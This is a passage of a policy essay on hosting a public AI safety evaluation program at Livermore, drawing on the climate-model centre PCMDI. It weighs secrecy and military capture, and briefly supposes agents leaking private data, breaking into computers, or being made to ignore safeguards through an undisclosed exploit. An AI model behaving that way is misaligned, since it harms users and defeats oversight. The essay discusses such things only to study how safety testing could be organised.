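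The program would then do much of what PCMDI did. Its staff would put transcripts from both institutes into one format and label each with the model version, scaffold, settings and attempt number, much as CMIP labels its runs. Outside teams could propose their own analyses. A privacy lawyer might study which kinds of information agents fail to recognise as private, and a linguist might look for problems that appear only in Kiswahili. The reserve tasks would become public after the next round, when seeing them would no longer give anyone an advantage.

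Researchers could also examine the internal calculations of the open-weight models. They might find that these calculations distinguish private from public information even when the model leaks the private information, which would suggest that the model detects the problem but fails to act on it. Companies with closed models would have to give researchers secure access or run the analysis for them.

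Livermore could host this test without using any classified information, though so could a university with enough computers and permanent staff.

The arrangement would be much harder to use for tests involving hacking or biological weapons, because a transcript of a successful run could serve as instructions. The organisers might publish only the general method and a broad result, and ask a trusted institute in another country to repeat the work. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to explore coordinated tests and to send sensitive reports through channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This would help catch mistakes, but the public would have to trust a small group of allied governments.

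### How military value could take over the program

AI is so useful for weapons and intelligence that a civilian safety program at Livermore might not stay civilian for long. Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors the laboratory, makes part of this argument about Genesis. It calculates that about 89% of Livermore's 2027 budget request is for nuclear weapons activities, and concludes that most of the laboratory's AI work must be related to them. The budget alone doesn't prove this, but Livermore's own account of its AI work also suggests it. The group also argues that projects described as basic science can strengthen the staff, computers and facilities that the weapons programs use.

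Keeping staff would probably be the first problem. People who can find out how an AI agent breaks into a computer, or why it ignores an instruction, have skills that a weapons or intelligence program would want. The civilian program might struggle to keep them if a better-funded project in the same laboratory offered more interesting machines and longer contracts. The climate program probably faced less of this competition, because weapons programs had less use for experts on formatting rainfall data.

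The program might also lose access to computers. Testing AI models can take a lot of computing, as can weapons simulations and training new models for Genesis. If the laboratory had to choose in a hurry, it could easily postpone a test of how chatbots handle private data.

Secrecy could do the most harm, because it would affect the program's purpose. Suppose a researcher discovers a way to make several companies' agents ignore their safeguards. A public program would tell the companies and publish the finding once they had fixed the problem. An intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and use it against an adversary's systems. Officials might also want to suppress evidence that a model the military had just bought was unreliable. The researcher could face pressure to keep quiet even if the experiment used only public information.

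The White House reportedly asked to keep new AI models from British testers, which suggests that officials already see early access to them as a security matter. No comparable dispute seems to have arisen over access to climate models.

### Whether separation would work

A supporter of hosting the program at Livermore could reply that the laboratory already knows how to keep different kinds of work apart. With separate funding, weapons managers could not reassign the civilian staff without finding the money to pay them. The program could have its own building and computers outside the classified area, as the unclassified computing centre eventually did. Its rules could specify in advance which kinds of results are public, who can delay a paper and for how long. Research likely to produce dangerous details would take place elsewhere, under different rules.

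Some features of PCMDI could carry over to public AI safety research. Civilian money kept this open program going at a weapons laboratory for more than thirty years. Foreign scientists helped to direct AMIP, and Livermore's staff published findings that annoyed politicians. An AI researcher could probably tolerate the laboratory's usual review of two to four weeks, although the delay would matter more in AI because the field moves faster than climate science.

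There is much less evidence about whether the separation would hold if the weapons programs wanted what the civilian program had. They had little reason to classify CMIP data or take over PCMDI's computers. Climate science came closest to such a conflict over nuclear winter, where Ross found that weapons laboratory scientists and civilian researchers did not collaborate. That doesn't show that the laboratories suppressed anything, but it gives some reason to doubt that they would be open about subjects with military importance.

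We also can't tell from PCMDI what would have happened to staff with skills that weapons programs badly needed. Its employees might have stayed because the barriers worked, or because nobody tried hard to recruit them. Personnel records from other unclassified groups at Livermore, especially in computing, would be better evidence.

PCMDI's partners could publish without Livermore's approval, which suggests one practical safeguard. An AI program could send transcripts to institutes in other countries as soon as it produced them, so a later decision to classify the results would come too late. A government might agree to this for tests of how agents handle office email, but almost certainly not for tests that could reveal a new way to attack a power grid.
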